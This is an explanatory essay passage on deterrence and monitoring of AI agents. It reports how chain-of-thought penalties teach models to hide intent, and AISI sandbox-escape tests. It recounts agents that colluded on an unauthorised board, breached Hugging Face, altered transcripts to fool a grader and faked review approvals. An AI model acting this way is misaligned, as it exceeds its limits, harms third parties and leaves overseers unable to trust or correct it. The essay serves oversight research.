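Independent measurements have also revealed air pollution that official monitoring missed. Some American monitoring stations record air quality only once every six days, on dates that the government publishes in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, compared satellite readings for the same places and found significantly worse air on the days when the stations were off. The inspector general of the US Environmental Protection Agency later found a similar gap at stations that run every third day, where fine-particle pollution was on average 9% higher on the off days (EPA OIG, *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring*, 2025). The inspector general did not accuse any particular site of cheating, but recommended that the agency stop publicising the schedule and regularly compare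 its stations' readings with other data. The agency agreed to both recommendations.

### From vendors to software agents

The trial shows that concealment can, within weeks, undo much of what inspections achieve. How far its findings apply to software agents depends first on whether they learn from inspections.

*PROBE* (2026) describes a rough equivalent of a mystery shopper for language-model agents that use tools. One model poses as a user and tries to get another to break its operator's policies. The posing model sees only the conversation, as a shopper would, but automatic checks then search the agent's private record of tool calls to see whether it broke a rule. The audited agent does not change between audits, so it cannot adapt like a vendor who moves her fish to the cooler after the third inspection. The audit therefore measures how the agent behaves now, not how it would adapt to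 being audited.

A frozen agent with no memory between tasks may be easier to police than a vendor, because it can't carry what it learns from one inspection to the next. Agents that keep records of past tasks, or that continue to train while the monitor is in use, may be harder to police. If a thousand copies of a program share what they learn, inspecting each copy once lets all of them learn from a thousand inspections. Vendors in the simulation needed about seven, so holding back inspections would hardly slow the copies' learning. The copies would also soon learn the true inspection rate, so they might almost immediately reach the long run, in which frequent inspection deters more.

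The long-run outcome depends on how effective concealment can become. The model caps the vendor's success at 70%, which is plausible for fish because she has to bring the hake to the market to sell it, and an inspector who searches thoroughly will find it. This cap does not apply to a software agent that can erase every trace of a violation.

The trial cannot settle this even for people. It lasted one month, which is about when the model predicts frequent inspections will look worst, and the ban ended before anyone could observe the reversal. The vendors also saw $200 as a serious loss, so the trial provides no evidence about agents that may not care about a penalty.

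Another difficulty in repeating the measurement with software is that a language model may notice that a request looks like a test, for example from an odd file name or a customer with no history. If it then behaves well, the hidden measurement records how the model treats people it takes for inspectors. The shoppers in Chile succeeded because market vendors do not know most of their customers, so an unfamiliar shopper did not make them suspicious.

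## Penalising language models for the reasoning a monitor can see

Inspections in Chile deterred some vendors because they wanted to keep their $200. A language model may have no comparable preference, but its developer can build the penalty into training, where the model's preferences matter little. Many models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and a monitor that reads it may find plans to break a rule. A developer might try to stop such plans by penalising them during training.

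### Training penalties and threatened sanctions

A threatened sanction works by influencing the agent's decision. Becker's driver knew about the fine, estimated the odds and chose where to park. A training penalty instead changes the agent itself. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. A training penalty is a deduction from that score, and it can change the model's behaviour even if the model does not know about it.

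Training can therefore remove a behaviour even from an agent that no threat of sanctions would deter. But a violation after release does not change the model unless the developer trains it further.

The more serious difficulty, as in Hochberg's model, is that training still rewards the violations a monitor misses. If the penalty depends on visible signs of a violation, the language model learns to avoid those signs. It stops committing the violation only if doing so earns more reward than violating without the signs.

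### Learning what the group punishes

Experiments with simpler agents had already shown how closely learners adapt to whatever gets punished. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes simulated agents that learn a norm by watching who punishes whom. In one game, the agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Berries grow faster the more one colour dominates, so the group does best if it agrees on a colour. But half the agents get double the reward from red berries and half from green ones, and all of them would rather eat than plant. Any agent can "zap" another. The first zap freezes the target for a while, and a second one soon afterwards removes it temporarily and deducts 10 points from its score.

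Each agent uses the public record of zaps to train a classifier, a small program that predicts whom the group would punish. The agent earns a bonus for zapping anyone the classifier picks out, and loses twice as much for zapping anyone else. Groups of these agents agreed on a colour more often than groups without the classifier, and they earned more even after subtracting what they lost from being zapped.

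In some runs the agents agreed on blue, which none of them preferred. An early tendency to plant blue and punish free riders was enough to start this convention, because a behaviour is wrong in the game only if the group has punished something similar before.

These agents also judge one another by colour. Each takes on the colour of the berry it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, so a grey agent is probably a free rider. Colour is a fairly reliable sign because an agent has to plant a berry to take on its colour. Written reasoning is a less reliable sign of cheating because a model may be able to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning.

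Vinitsky and colleagues had to freeze the classifiers partway through training because, when the classifiers kept learning, the group's earnings rose early and then fell. One possible reason is that once agents stop doing what gets punished, the classifier gets no more examples of it and stops recognising the behaviour as forbidden, so the behaviour returns. A developer who keeps retraining a monitor on recent violations could have the same problem.

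### Penalising visible intent

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, which examined what happens when training penalises a model for its visible reasoning. Monitoring that reasoning can detect misbehaviour far more effectively than monitoring actions and outputs alone, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. But Baker and colleagues found that a model trained against such a monitor can keep misbehaving while its reasoning no longer contains anything the monitor detects.

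An invented example shows how the process Hochberg described unfolds over rounds of training. A model attempts tasks that it can solve honestly 30% of the time. It can also cheat, which scores 1 if the monitor misses it and 0 if the monitor detects it. The monitor detects 95% of cheating attempts when the model's reasoning states the intention to cheat, and 20% when it doesn't. On average, an honest attempt scores 0.3, a cheat with stated intent 0.05 and a cheat without it 0.8. Each round of training multiplies the share of each behaviour by its average score, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

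| Rounds of training | Honest attempts | Cheats that state the intention | Cheats that don't | Attempts the monitor flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39% | 1% | 37% |
| 1 | 87% | 9% | 4% | 10% |
| 2 | 88% | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| 3 | 76% | 0.2% | 24% | 5% |
| 5 | 31% | almost none | 69% | 14% |

The penalty cuts cheating from 40% of attempts to 12% over the first two rounds, but after three more rounds the model cheats more than it did at the start.

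The outcome depends on whether honest work earns more reward than undetected cheating. If the model could solve 90% of the tasks honestly, an honest attempt would earn 0.9 on average, more than any kind of cheat, and the model would learn to work honestly. The penalty is most likely to backfire on tasks that are too hard for the model, where cheating also gains the most over honest work.

### How well models control what they write

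The example assumes that the model cheats without saying so in 1% of attempts. If it never did that, training would have nothing to amplify. In March 2026, OpenAI reported encouraging results from tests of whether models can follow instructions about what their reasoning should look like, an ability it calls controllability. Leading models were surprisingly bad at this. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Larger models did somewhat better, but models did worse when they thought for longer or had more post-training, which is the training that follows a model's initial training on text.

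Later results were less comforting. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, trained models on one set of such instructions and tested them on another. Controllability rose by 5.9% on average. The two sets resemble each other, but the increase was still 5.0% without the most similar instruction, which asks for capital letters. The result may not apply to agents that work through many steps.

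In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, reported that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can each increase controllability. This seems to conflict with the March finding about post-training. Presumably the effect depends on what the training rewards.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published its own measurements in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but they struggle to keep this up when it runs to tens of thousands of words. The models had explicit instructions to do this, and AISI gives no figures for how often models do it in ordinary use.

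A model's poor control over its reasoning also gives a developer only limited protection. Suppose the model in the example starts out cheating without saying so in only 0.001% of attempts instead of 1%. The ratio of these cheats to honest attempts still grows by a factor of 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, in every round, so starting a thousand times lower delays the outcome by only about seven rounds. Poor control prevents the outcome only if this kind of cheating is so rare that it never occurs during training.

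### Leaving the reasoning unpenalised

Baker and colleagues proposed that developers stop penalising reasoning and train only against monitors that see the model's outputs. Training would then not directly reward misleading reasoning, and developers could keep reading the reasoning to learn what the model intends.

The drawback is that the developer does not act on some of what the monitor finds. In the extreme case, nothing in the example is penalised and every cheat earns full marks. After five rounds, almost every attempt is a cheat, but nearly all of them state the intention, and the monitor flags 93% of attempts. With the penalty, 69% of attempts are cheats and the monitor flags 14%. The unpenalised model behaves worse, but its developer knows that the training has gone wrong. The flags are useful only if the developer is then prepared to repair the tasks or decide not to release the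 model.

Developers who avoid supervising the reasoning directly also give up other benefits. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that such supervision could teach models to reason more safely. It could also help with tasks whose results are hard to evaluate, since a grader who cannot tell whether a long proof or a business plan is good may still be able to judge the steps that led to it.

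The proposal also leaves some pressure on the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that penalising outputs alone can still make reasoning less informative, in two ways. First, a model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Second, the reasoning comes before the answer and influences it. Suppose an answer looks acceptable nine times in ten after bland reasoning, and five times in ten after reasoning that openly considers cheating. Training reinforces everything the model wrote in a successful attempt, so bland reasoning becomes more common even though no grader read it. The paper proposes a remedy for each problem, and together they improved both monitorability and task performance compared with ordinary training.

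Even fixing flaws in the training tasks can put pressure on models' reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* notes that when a developer relies on the monitor to find these flaws, the ones that models exploit without mentioning them in their reasoning don't get fixed. Over many training runs, this may favour models whose reasoning reveals less.

### When developers penalise reasoning by accident

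Developers have also had trouble following the rule. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety group Redwood Research criticised Anthropic for letting graders see its models' reasoning and applauded OpenAI for apparently avoiding this. OpenAI then built a system to search its past training runs and found that it had made the same mistake.

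Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's account. The affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, whereas 8% of training episodes had exposed the reasoning for three Anthropic models. OpenAI found no measurable effect of the reasoning on the graders' scores, and its measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Redwood's reviewer wrote that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news had raised.

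The remaining concern is about things a model says very rarely. Suppose it mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowers its score only in those cases. The penalty would then apply to 0.0015% of all attempts (the review gives a figure ten times higher, an arithmetic error), and neither of OpenAI's checks would be likely to detect it. The model might still learn to stop mentioning the desire, because training runs are so large. The reviewer guesses that this one may have involved ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text. If access to the reasoning changed 1% of the affected grader's scores, the changed scores would cover 1.5 billion tokens.

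OpenAI also ran experiments with deliberate penalties, nearly all of them on more samples than the accident had affected, and saw no substantial change in the properties it measured. Redwood Research finds this convincing for those properties but not for rare statements about a model's goals, which may respond to training at a different speed. Its reviewer puts the chance that the accident suppressed such statements at perhaps 3%. If it did, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal harmful actions as the model took them, but the developer would have lost earlier evidence that something was wrong.

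The same review warns against focusing too much on keeping graders from seeing the reasoning. Developers sometimes train new models on text written by older ones, and a new model may inherit uninformative reasoning from them. This and the spillover from penalties on outputs could plausibly matter more than a small amount of accidental grading of the reasoning.

### Reasoning that the model doesn't need to write

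Penalties affect what a model writes about its plans, but not whether it has to write anything. If a model can only make progress on a hard task by writing out intermediate steps, it will leave a trace of its plan in the text. A more capable model may not need to write out those steps.

AISI measured this with mathematics problems. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of difficulty, and solving mathematics problems is different from planning to deceive someone, but the figures suggest that models can now do much more reasoning out of a monitor's sight. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, describes safety researchers raising the same concern in September,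 and notes that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes.

OpenAI's November study traces this ability largely to the model's initial training on text. Models with lower perplexity, which predict text better, can do more without writing their reasoning down, and some changes in architecture add to the effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents evidence for the same relationship. Better text prediction is one of the main ways developers improve their models, so the reasoning could become less informative even if a developer followed the proposal perfectly. Wang and colleagues call their measures imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

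If the reasoning stops being useful, the monitor has to rely on the model's actions. AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only what they did. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The rate was 32% for a newer model whose developer AISI did not name. Mythos refused to try in 64% of its test runs, and AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The results show a clear upward trend in models' ability to escape a weak sandbox undetected when told to.

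In *Loss of Oversight*, an earlier AISI report based partly on interviews with 25 experts, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) describe monitoring of actions as a minimum safeguard that works where a harmful action is obviously incriminating but isn't sufficient alone. Developers have begun to use simple methods that read a model's internal states instead of its text, but according to the report, the more advanced methods are too immature to make up for the loss of readable reasoning.

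### Rewarding reasoning that gives the answer away

Some researchers would rather train the reasoning to be informative than leave it alone. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a final stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its own output. Their measure is mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about what the model will produce:

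I(R; O) = H(O) − H(O | R).

Here R is the reasoning, O is the output, and H is the uncertainty in bits. If a model cheats in half of its attempts, a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty about whether it will cheat. The reasoning removes the whole bit if it always reveals whether the model will cheat, and removes nothing if it reads the same in both cases.

The reward uses no monitor and doesn't judge whether the output is good, so a model gains nothing by making its plans look innocent. Bakker and Anwar tested the reward on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, including one that had learned to evade a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not degraded.

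Mutual information does not require that a person can follow the text, since a private code would score as well as plain English. The monitors' better results suggest that the models did not develop such a code in these experiments, although stronger training might push them towards one. Unlike simply withholding penalties, the method rewards a model for writing reasoning that predicts its answer even when it could work out the answer silently, which might preserve some readable reasoning after the model has stopped needing it.

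## The OpenAI agents that expected a check, July 2026

In July 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI changed their behaviour because of a penalty that did not exist. They believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify them for cheating. While looking for ways around this scorer, hundreds of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

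### The norm and the imagined monitor

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well an agent can break into software. Each task names one flaw in a program. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a piece of text called a flag and submit it. The norm was to use only the named flaw, and the instructions said an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way. OpenAI also meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, to measure everything the models could do.

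Some agents found a way to communicate, and within hours they could produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. They had also read the ExploitGym paper, which says that a correct flag is not enough and that the agent must have used the intended flaw. The agents concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts, the records of what they did, and disqualify any agent with an unearned flag. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the grader did not include this second check, so an agent could have submitted an unearned flag and passed.

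Agents that had already seen such a flag described themselves as "poisoned". They expected the scorer to look for where the flag first appeared in a transcript, so they thought even a convincing solution later would not help them. Some warned newcomers not to look at the flags for their own tasks.

### What the agents did

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from OpenAI's records. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents shared an unauthorised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which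 was already public.

Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. ExploitGym's developers had included such tasks by accident, because it is hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is usable. They estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

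The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the effort to learn about the scorer. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in learning about the scorer or getting access to it, and 89 in finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Understanding the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60 of them. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, but also says many agents continued the attack days after they had the correct flag because of what they believed about the grader.

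The agents also tried to falsify their transcripts. At least 20% of the agents studied showed clear interest in doing so, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7%, contained altered entries. All the alterations that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. In the transcripts they examined, they found no agent that had faked a whole solution this way or removed earlier evidence of cheating. OpenAI's technical report states that none of the tampering OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This seems to conflict with the altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI supplied, unless its graders and monitors use a different record.

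The agents mostly tried to deceive software, often reasoning about how to get past automated security checks but rarely about how to avoid detection by people. They wrote quite openly about their plans in their chains of thought, apparently assuming that the scorer would read their actions but not their reasoning.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but only a handful refused to take part or vetoed particular tactics. One that carried on reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. Some thought that reporting was not their job, while others saw no way to do it. Unlike the agents on Alechina and colleagues' website, they were not rewarded for reporting a violation.

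OpenAI's monitoring was much weaker than its agents imagined. On 27 June, before the attack, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It later found that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

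### How much the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, but these turned out to cover only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then invited them back and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. To test whether this set was complete, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random and looked for their senders. They found the exact action behind 93 messages and a likely sender for six more. They estimate that the final set covers a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

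The investigators could not question the research model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. Their remit did not cover how the model came to behave this way in training or whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It withheld some details of how the research model was trained and used, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from what they flag in the text.

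Wijk and colleagues took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They say they also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

The material was far too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They did not catch it lying, but they are not confident that they would have. The counts of agents and altered transcripts rest on fairly concrete evidence. The figures on motives are less reliable, because a model sorted the 100 agents by their apparent motives and the investigators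 did not have time to check its work carefully.

### What the expected check achieved

In one sense the threat of a sanction worked, even though nobody was going to impose one. The agents had correct flags within hours, but many kept working for days instead of submitting them. If they had known how the grader worked, they would probably have submitted the flags and finished. OpenAI would then have recorded false scores, but the agents would have had much less reason to attack Hugging Face.

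Because the agents expected an audit, an unearned flag had no value to them unless they could make it look earned, so by 10 July most messages on the board were about ways to deceive the scorer. In Gans and Holden's model, agents that still violate under stronger auditing put more effort into hiding it. Here, merely expecting an audit led the agents to put in that effort, and their attempts to get around it did far more harm than a false answer on a test.

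Even the deterrence may have been temporary. An agent with an impossible task has no honest answer to submit, so it loses nothing by submitting the unearned flag when its time runs out. One agent near the end of its run seems to have settled for submitting it. Many others stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because an outside process shut them down, and nobody knows what they would have submitted.

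It is also unclear why the agents turned to concealment so readily. In a commentary on the investigation, Adrianne LaNeave offers two explanations. The first is that any capable agent that expects to be judged may work out that it benefits from controlling what the judge sees. The second is that the models may have been following a familiar human story, in which somebody does wrong, fears exposure and makes things worse by covering it up. LaNeave tentatively favours the second, partly because nothing the agents knew about this scorer led them to assume it would skip their reasoning.

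LaNeave also proposes a test: telling agents exactly what the evaluator can see, what it penalises and what happens if they admit a mistake. If they conceal just as much as agents left to guess, false beliefs about the evaluator did not cause the concealment. Nobody has yet reported running this test on the agents involved.

A third possibility is that OpenAI had trained the model against a monitor and so taught it to hide, as in the previous section. Hochberg points out that the incident does not establish this and that the agents discussed their tampering openly in their reasoning. A model that had learned to hide its intentions from a monitor that read its reasoning would presumably have written less about them.

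### Why cheating was never worse than stopping

Gans and Holden explain the incident by comparing what an agent could gain by cheating with what it could gain by stopping. The grader gave credit only for a correct flag, so an agent that stopped and reported that the task was impossible got none. The worst sanction the agents expected was disqualification, which also meant no credit, so trying to cheat could not leave an agent worse off than stopping.

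A small change might have been enough to alter this. Suppose a pass is worth 1 and the task is impossible. The agent expects the scorer to catch every unearned flag unless the agent deceives it, which works one time in twenty.

| Scoring rule | Stopping earns | Submitting the flag openly earns | Trying to deceive the scorer earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disqualification only, as the agents expected | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
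| Detected cheating also costs 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.045 |
| Disqualification only, but stopping earns 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |

Under the first rule, the agent's best choice is to attempt deception, even though the attempt nearly always fails. A small credit for stopping, or a small extra penalty, makes stopping the better choice.

This doesn't work for an agent that already considers itself poisoned. If it expects the extra penalty anyway, stopping earns −0.1, and deception is again better, at −0.045. The credit for stopping also fails if an agent loses it by having seen the flag. Gans and Holden conclude that agents which believed themselves disqualified had nothing further to lose. Some agents reasoned the same way and tried to persuade others to end their runs early in experiments that might reveal how the scorer worked, arguing that a poisoned agent gave up nothing. One agreed despite having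 a large budget left, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

The last part of the diagnosis is that OpenAI had fixed the grader in advance, so it was worth studying, and whatever one agent learned about it could help all the others. Sharing makes this problem worse. In the earlier example, the developer had to audit at least 10% of actions if finding out about an audit took an agent 9 units of effort. If ten agents split the effort of finding a method that works for all of them, each spends 0.9 units and the minimum rises to 91%.

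Gans and Holden judge that one of the three conditions for rare audits to deter violations was met, because evidence of the main violation survived the agents' known attempts to alter it. The other two conditions were under OpenAI's control and were not met. The sanction was too small, and agents could learn about the random draw for audits beforehand.

The diagnosis fits the agents' stated reasons well, but it treats each agent as pursuing its own score, whereas many agents gave time and information to others with no benefit to their own task. It also doesn't explain why the models cared about the score, since this was an evaluation rather than training. OpenAI's investigation suggests an answer. During one of the training runs behind the research model, attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common, and some of them earned reward, which reinforced the habit.

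Instructions also seem to matter. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises outside infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together. Still, if telling a model to stay within bounds has an effect anywhere near this large, the payoffs in the table are only part of the explanation.

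### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, which is the reform that best matches the diagnosis. This makes cheating worse than giving up, as long as the credit exceeds what the agent expects to gain from deception. In the example, a credit of 0.1 is enough when deception works one time in twenty, but not when it works one time in five. OpenAI has not said how large the credit is, or whether an agent can still earn it after seeing an answer it should not have seen.

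The new graders also assess how a model completed its task, which is roughly the check that the agents imagined. This check alone would make the agents' fears accurate, but they would still have a reason to deceive the graders. The size of the sanction therefore matters a great deal. OpenAI says it will use reward models, which score behaviour during training, to discourage misaligned conduct more widely. These could impose penalties larger than the credit for a task, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they will.

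Other reforms rely less on what an agent wants. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Shutting down a run works even on an agent that further penalties would not deter. This monitoring would have been very effective in July, when the agents wrote down what they were doing, but it will become less useful if models come to need less written reasoning.

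OpenAI is also isolating its test environments more strictly and training models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. The isolation is prevention in the sense used earlier, because it leaves agents fewer opportunities to study a grader or cooperate without permission. The training addresses the pressure agents put on one another, which Gans and Holden's account of a single agent does not cover.

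The question of when to choose the evaluator has received the least attention. OpenAI's announcement does not include choosing one at random after the agent has acted. Stricter isolation makes a fixed grader harder to study, but an agent can still prepare for that grader if it escapes or if, like these agents, it reads a published description.

### Evasion in ordinary coding work

The incident is weak evidence of how often agents evade monitoring. The 7% figure covers only transcripts of agents that had used the message board, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If it launched 20,000, the 96 agents with altered transcripts would be about 0.5% of the total, though nobody searched the remaining transcripts in the same way.

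A similar episode took place in May, when OpenAI agents used a German-language programming wiki to share ways to cheat on tasks and get around the company's restrictions. According to The Next Web, which cites a Reuters report from September, researchers traced more than 15,000 edits on the wiki to OpenAI agents. The behaviour has therefore occurred more than once, but these episodes don't establish how often it occurs.

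*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports how often agents evade monitoring in everyday use. Zhang and colleagues at Transluce, an organisation that studies the behaviour of AI systems, examined about 8,600 real sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. They counted it as monitor evasion when an agent weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission. In some cases, agents merged code without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. In others, an agent reasoned that it should not disable a test and then quietly did so.

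Severe monitor evasion occurred in about 95 of 4,990 sessions (1.9%) from SWE-chat, a public collection. In 3,671 sessions from Transluce's own staff, the rate rounded to 0.0%, which means one session at most. The often-quoted 2% therefore describes only the public collection, and the rate across both groups of sessions is about 1.1%. The difference between the groups suggests that the rate depends heavily on who uses the agents and for what. Zhang warns against comparing models, because each worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

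These rates depend on AI judges too. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Claude Opus 5 applied detailed criteria to each session. During development, GPT-5.6 Sol argued the opposite case whenever a session was marked severe, and the researchers used the disagreements to improve the criteria. They mainly wanted to avoid false alarms, so the judge may have missed some real cases. It also could only find what was in the transcript.

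The study provides less evidence about motive than about frequency. A case counts as severe if the misconduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live. An agent that skips a review out of haste can meet the second criterion without trying to hide anything. The 1.9% figure therefore includes both deliberate evasion and careless disregard for oversight, and it does not show how many agents expected a penalty.

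*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* comes closer to separating the two. Its agents worked on 20 small coding tasks in a closed environment where they could not tamper with their logs, and the researchers recorded cheating and concealment separately. The study found that one can occur without the other, and that an agent's own report is a weak safeguard. Admitted cheating and hidden cheating need different remedies, but a monitor that records only whether the task was completed properly would treat them alike.

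## How language models respond to penalties in games and simulated markets

The OpenAI agents changed course because of a penalty they imagined, but nobody varied that penalty to measure its effect. Other researchers have varied penalties in games, office role-plays and simulated markets. If the deterrence condition describes a model, it should comply more as the probability p or the size s of a sanction rises, and rewording the same rule and penalty should not change its behaviour. If a model reacts only to the wording, a designer can't predict its behaviour by multiplying p by s.

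### A game with a choice of rules

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had language models play a public goods game. Seven agents running on the same model play 15 rounds. Each round, every agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.6 and share it equally among the group, including those who gave nothing.

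Before contributing, each agent chooses between two groups. Members of one cannot react to each other's contributions, while members of the other can spend up to 20 further tokens on rewards and punishments. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on a punishment takes 3 from the target.

If all seven agents join the same group, an agent gets back 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of each token it contributes. Keeping all 20 tokens therefore leaves it 15.4 tokens better off than contributing them. Yet each agent earns 52 tokens a round if everyone contributes everything, compared with 40 if nobody contributes anything. Punishment can make free-riding unprofitable. If each of the other six members spends just one token on punishing a free rider, the free rider loses 18 tokens, more than the 15.4 it gained. But each member has an incentive to leave the punishing to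 others.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted the game from an experiment that Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) ran with people. Many participants at first avoided the group with sanctions, but nearly all had joined it by the end. The table compares these people with four ordinary language models and with OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before answering.

| Player | Chose the group with sanctions | Average contribution (out of 20) | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward |
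|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.9% (final rounds) | 18.3 | not reported | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0% | 0.50 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 42.9% | 9.3 | 7.2% | 0.22 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 70.5% | 12.6 | 29.5% | 0.88 |
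| o1-preview | 47.6% | 9.2 | 51.4% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 69.3% | 0.60 |

Llama's agents contributed as much as people did, but they gave about 17 rewards for every punishment, while people punished more than they rewarded. Rewards only transfer tokens between agents, whereas each punishment destroys four tokens. At the level they contributed, Llama's agents would have earned 51.2 tokens a round without any punishment. They earned 46.8, less than the 48.1 earned by GPT-4o's agents, although GPT-4o's agents contributed five tokens fewer.

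The paper's title attributes free-riding to reasoning, which fits the two o1 models better than o3-mini. With medium reasoning, o3-mini always joined the group with sanctions and never gave 5 tokens or fewer, but its contributions stayed rigidly around 10. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini with high reasoning each come from a single run.

Results from newer models weaken the title's claim further. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in one-off dilemmas of this kind. The recent models nearly always defected (chose the selfish action), whether or not they reasoned first, and only the older GPT-4o often cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues told the models to maximise their own points, whereas Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave them no goal, so the difference may come from the instructions as well as the models.

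### Did the punishment make a difference?

A model may have joined the group with sanctions for the extra 20 tokens, so joining doesn't show a preference for sanctions. According to the paper and one of its prompts, only members of that group received the tokens, though the reported payoffs make sense only if everyone did.

The models' written reasons suggest that fear of punishment played a small part. GPT-4o sorted these reasons into categories. The four ordinary models cited cooperation in 91.5% of their contribution decisions and avoiding punishment or retaliation in 13.5%.

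o1-mini responded to the sanctions mostly by avoiding them. It spent 72% of its turns in the group without sanctions, and on one of those turns it reasoned that nothing there enforced cooperation, so contributing nothing would maximise its payoff. An agent doesn't need to hide its violations if it can move somewhere without inspectors, as vendors in Chile did when they took their hake to another market.

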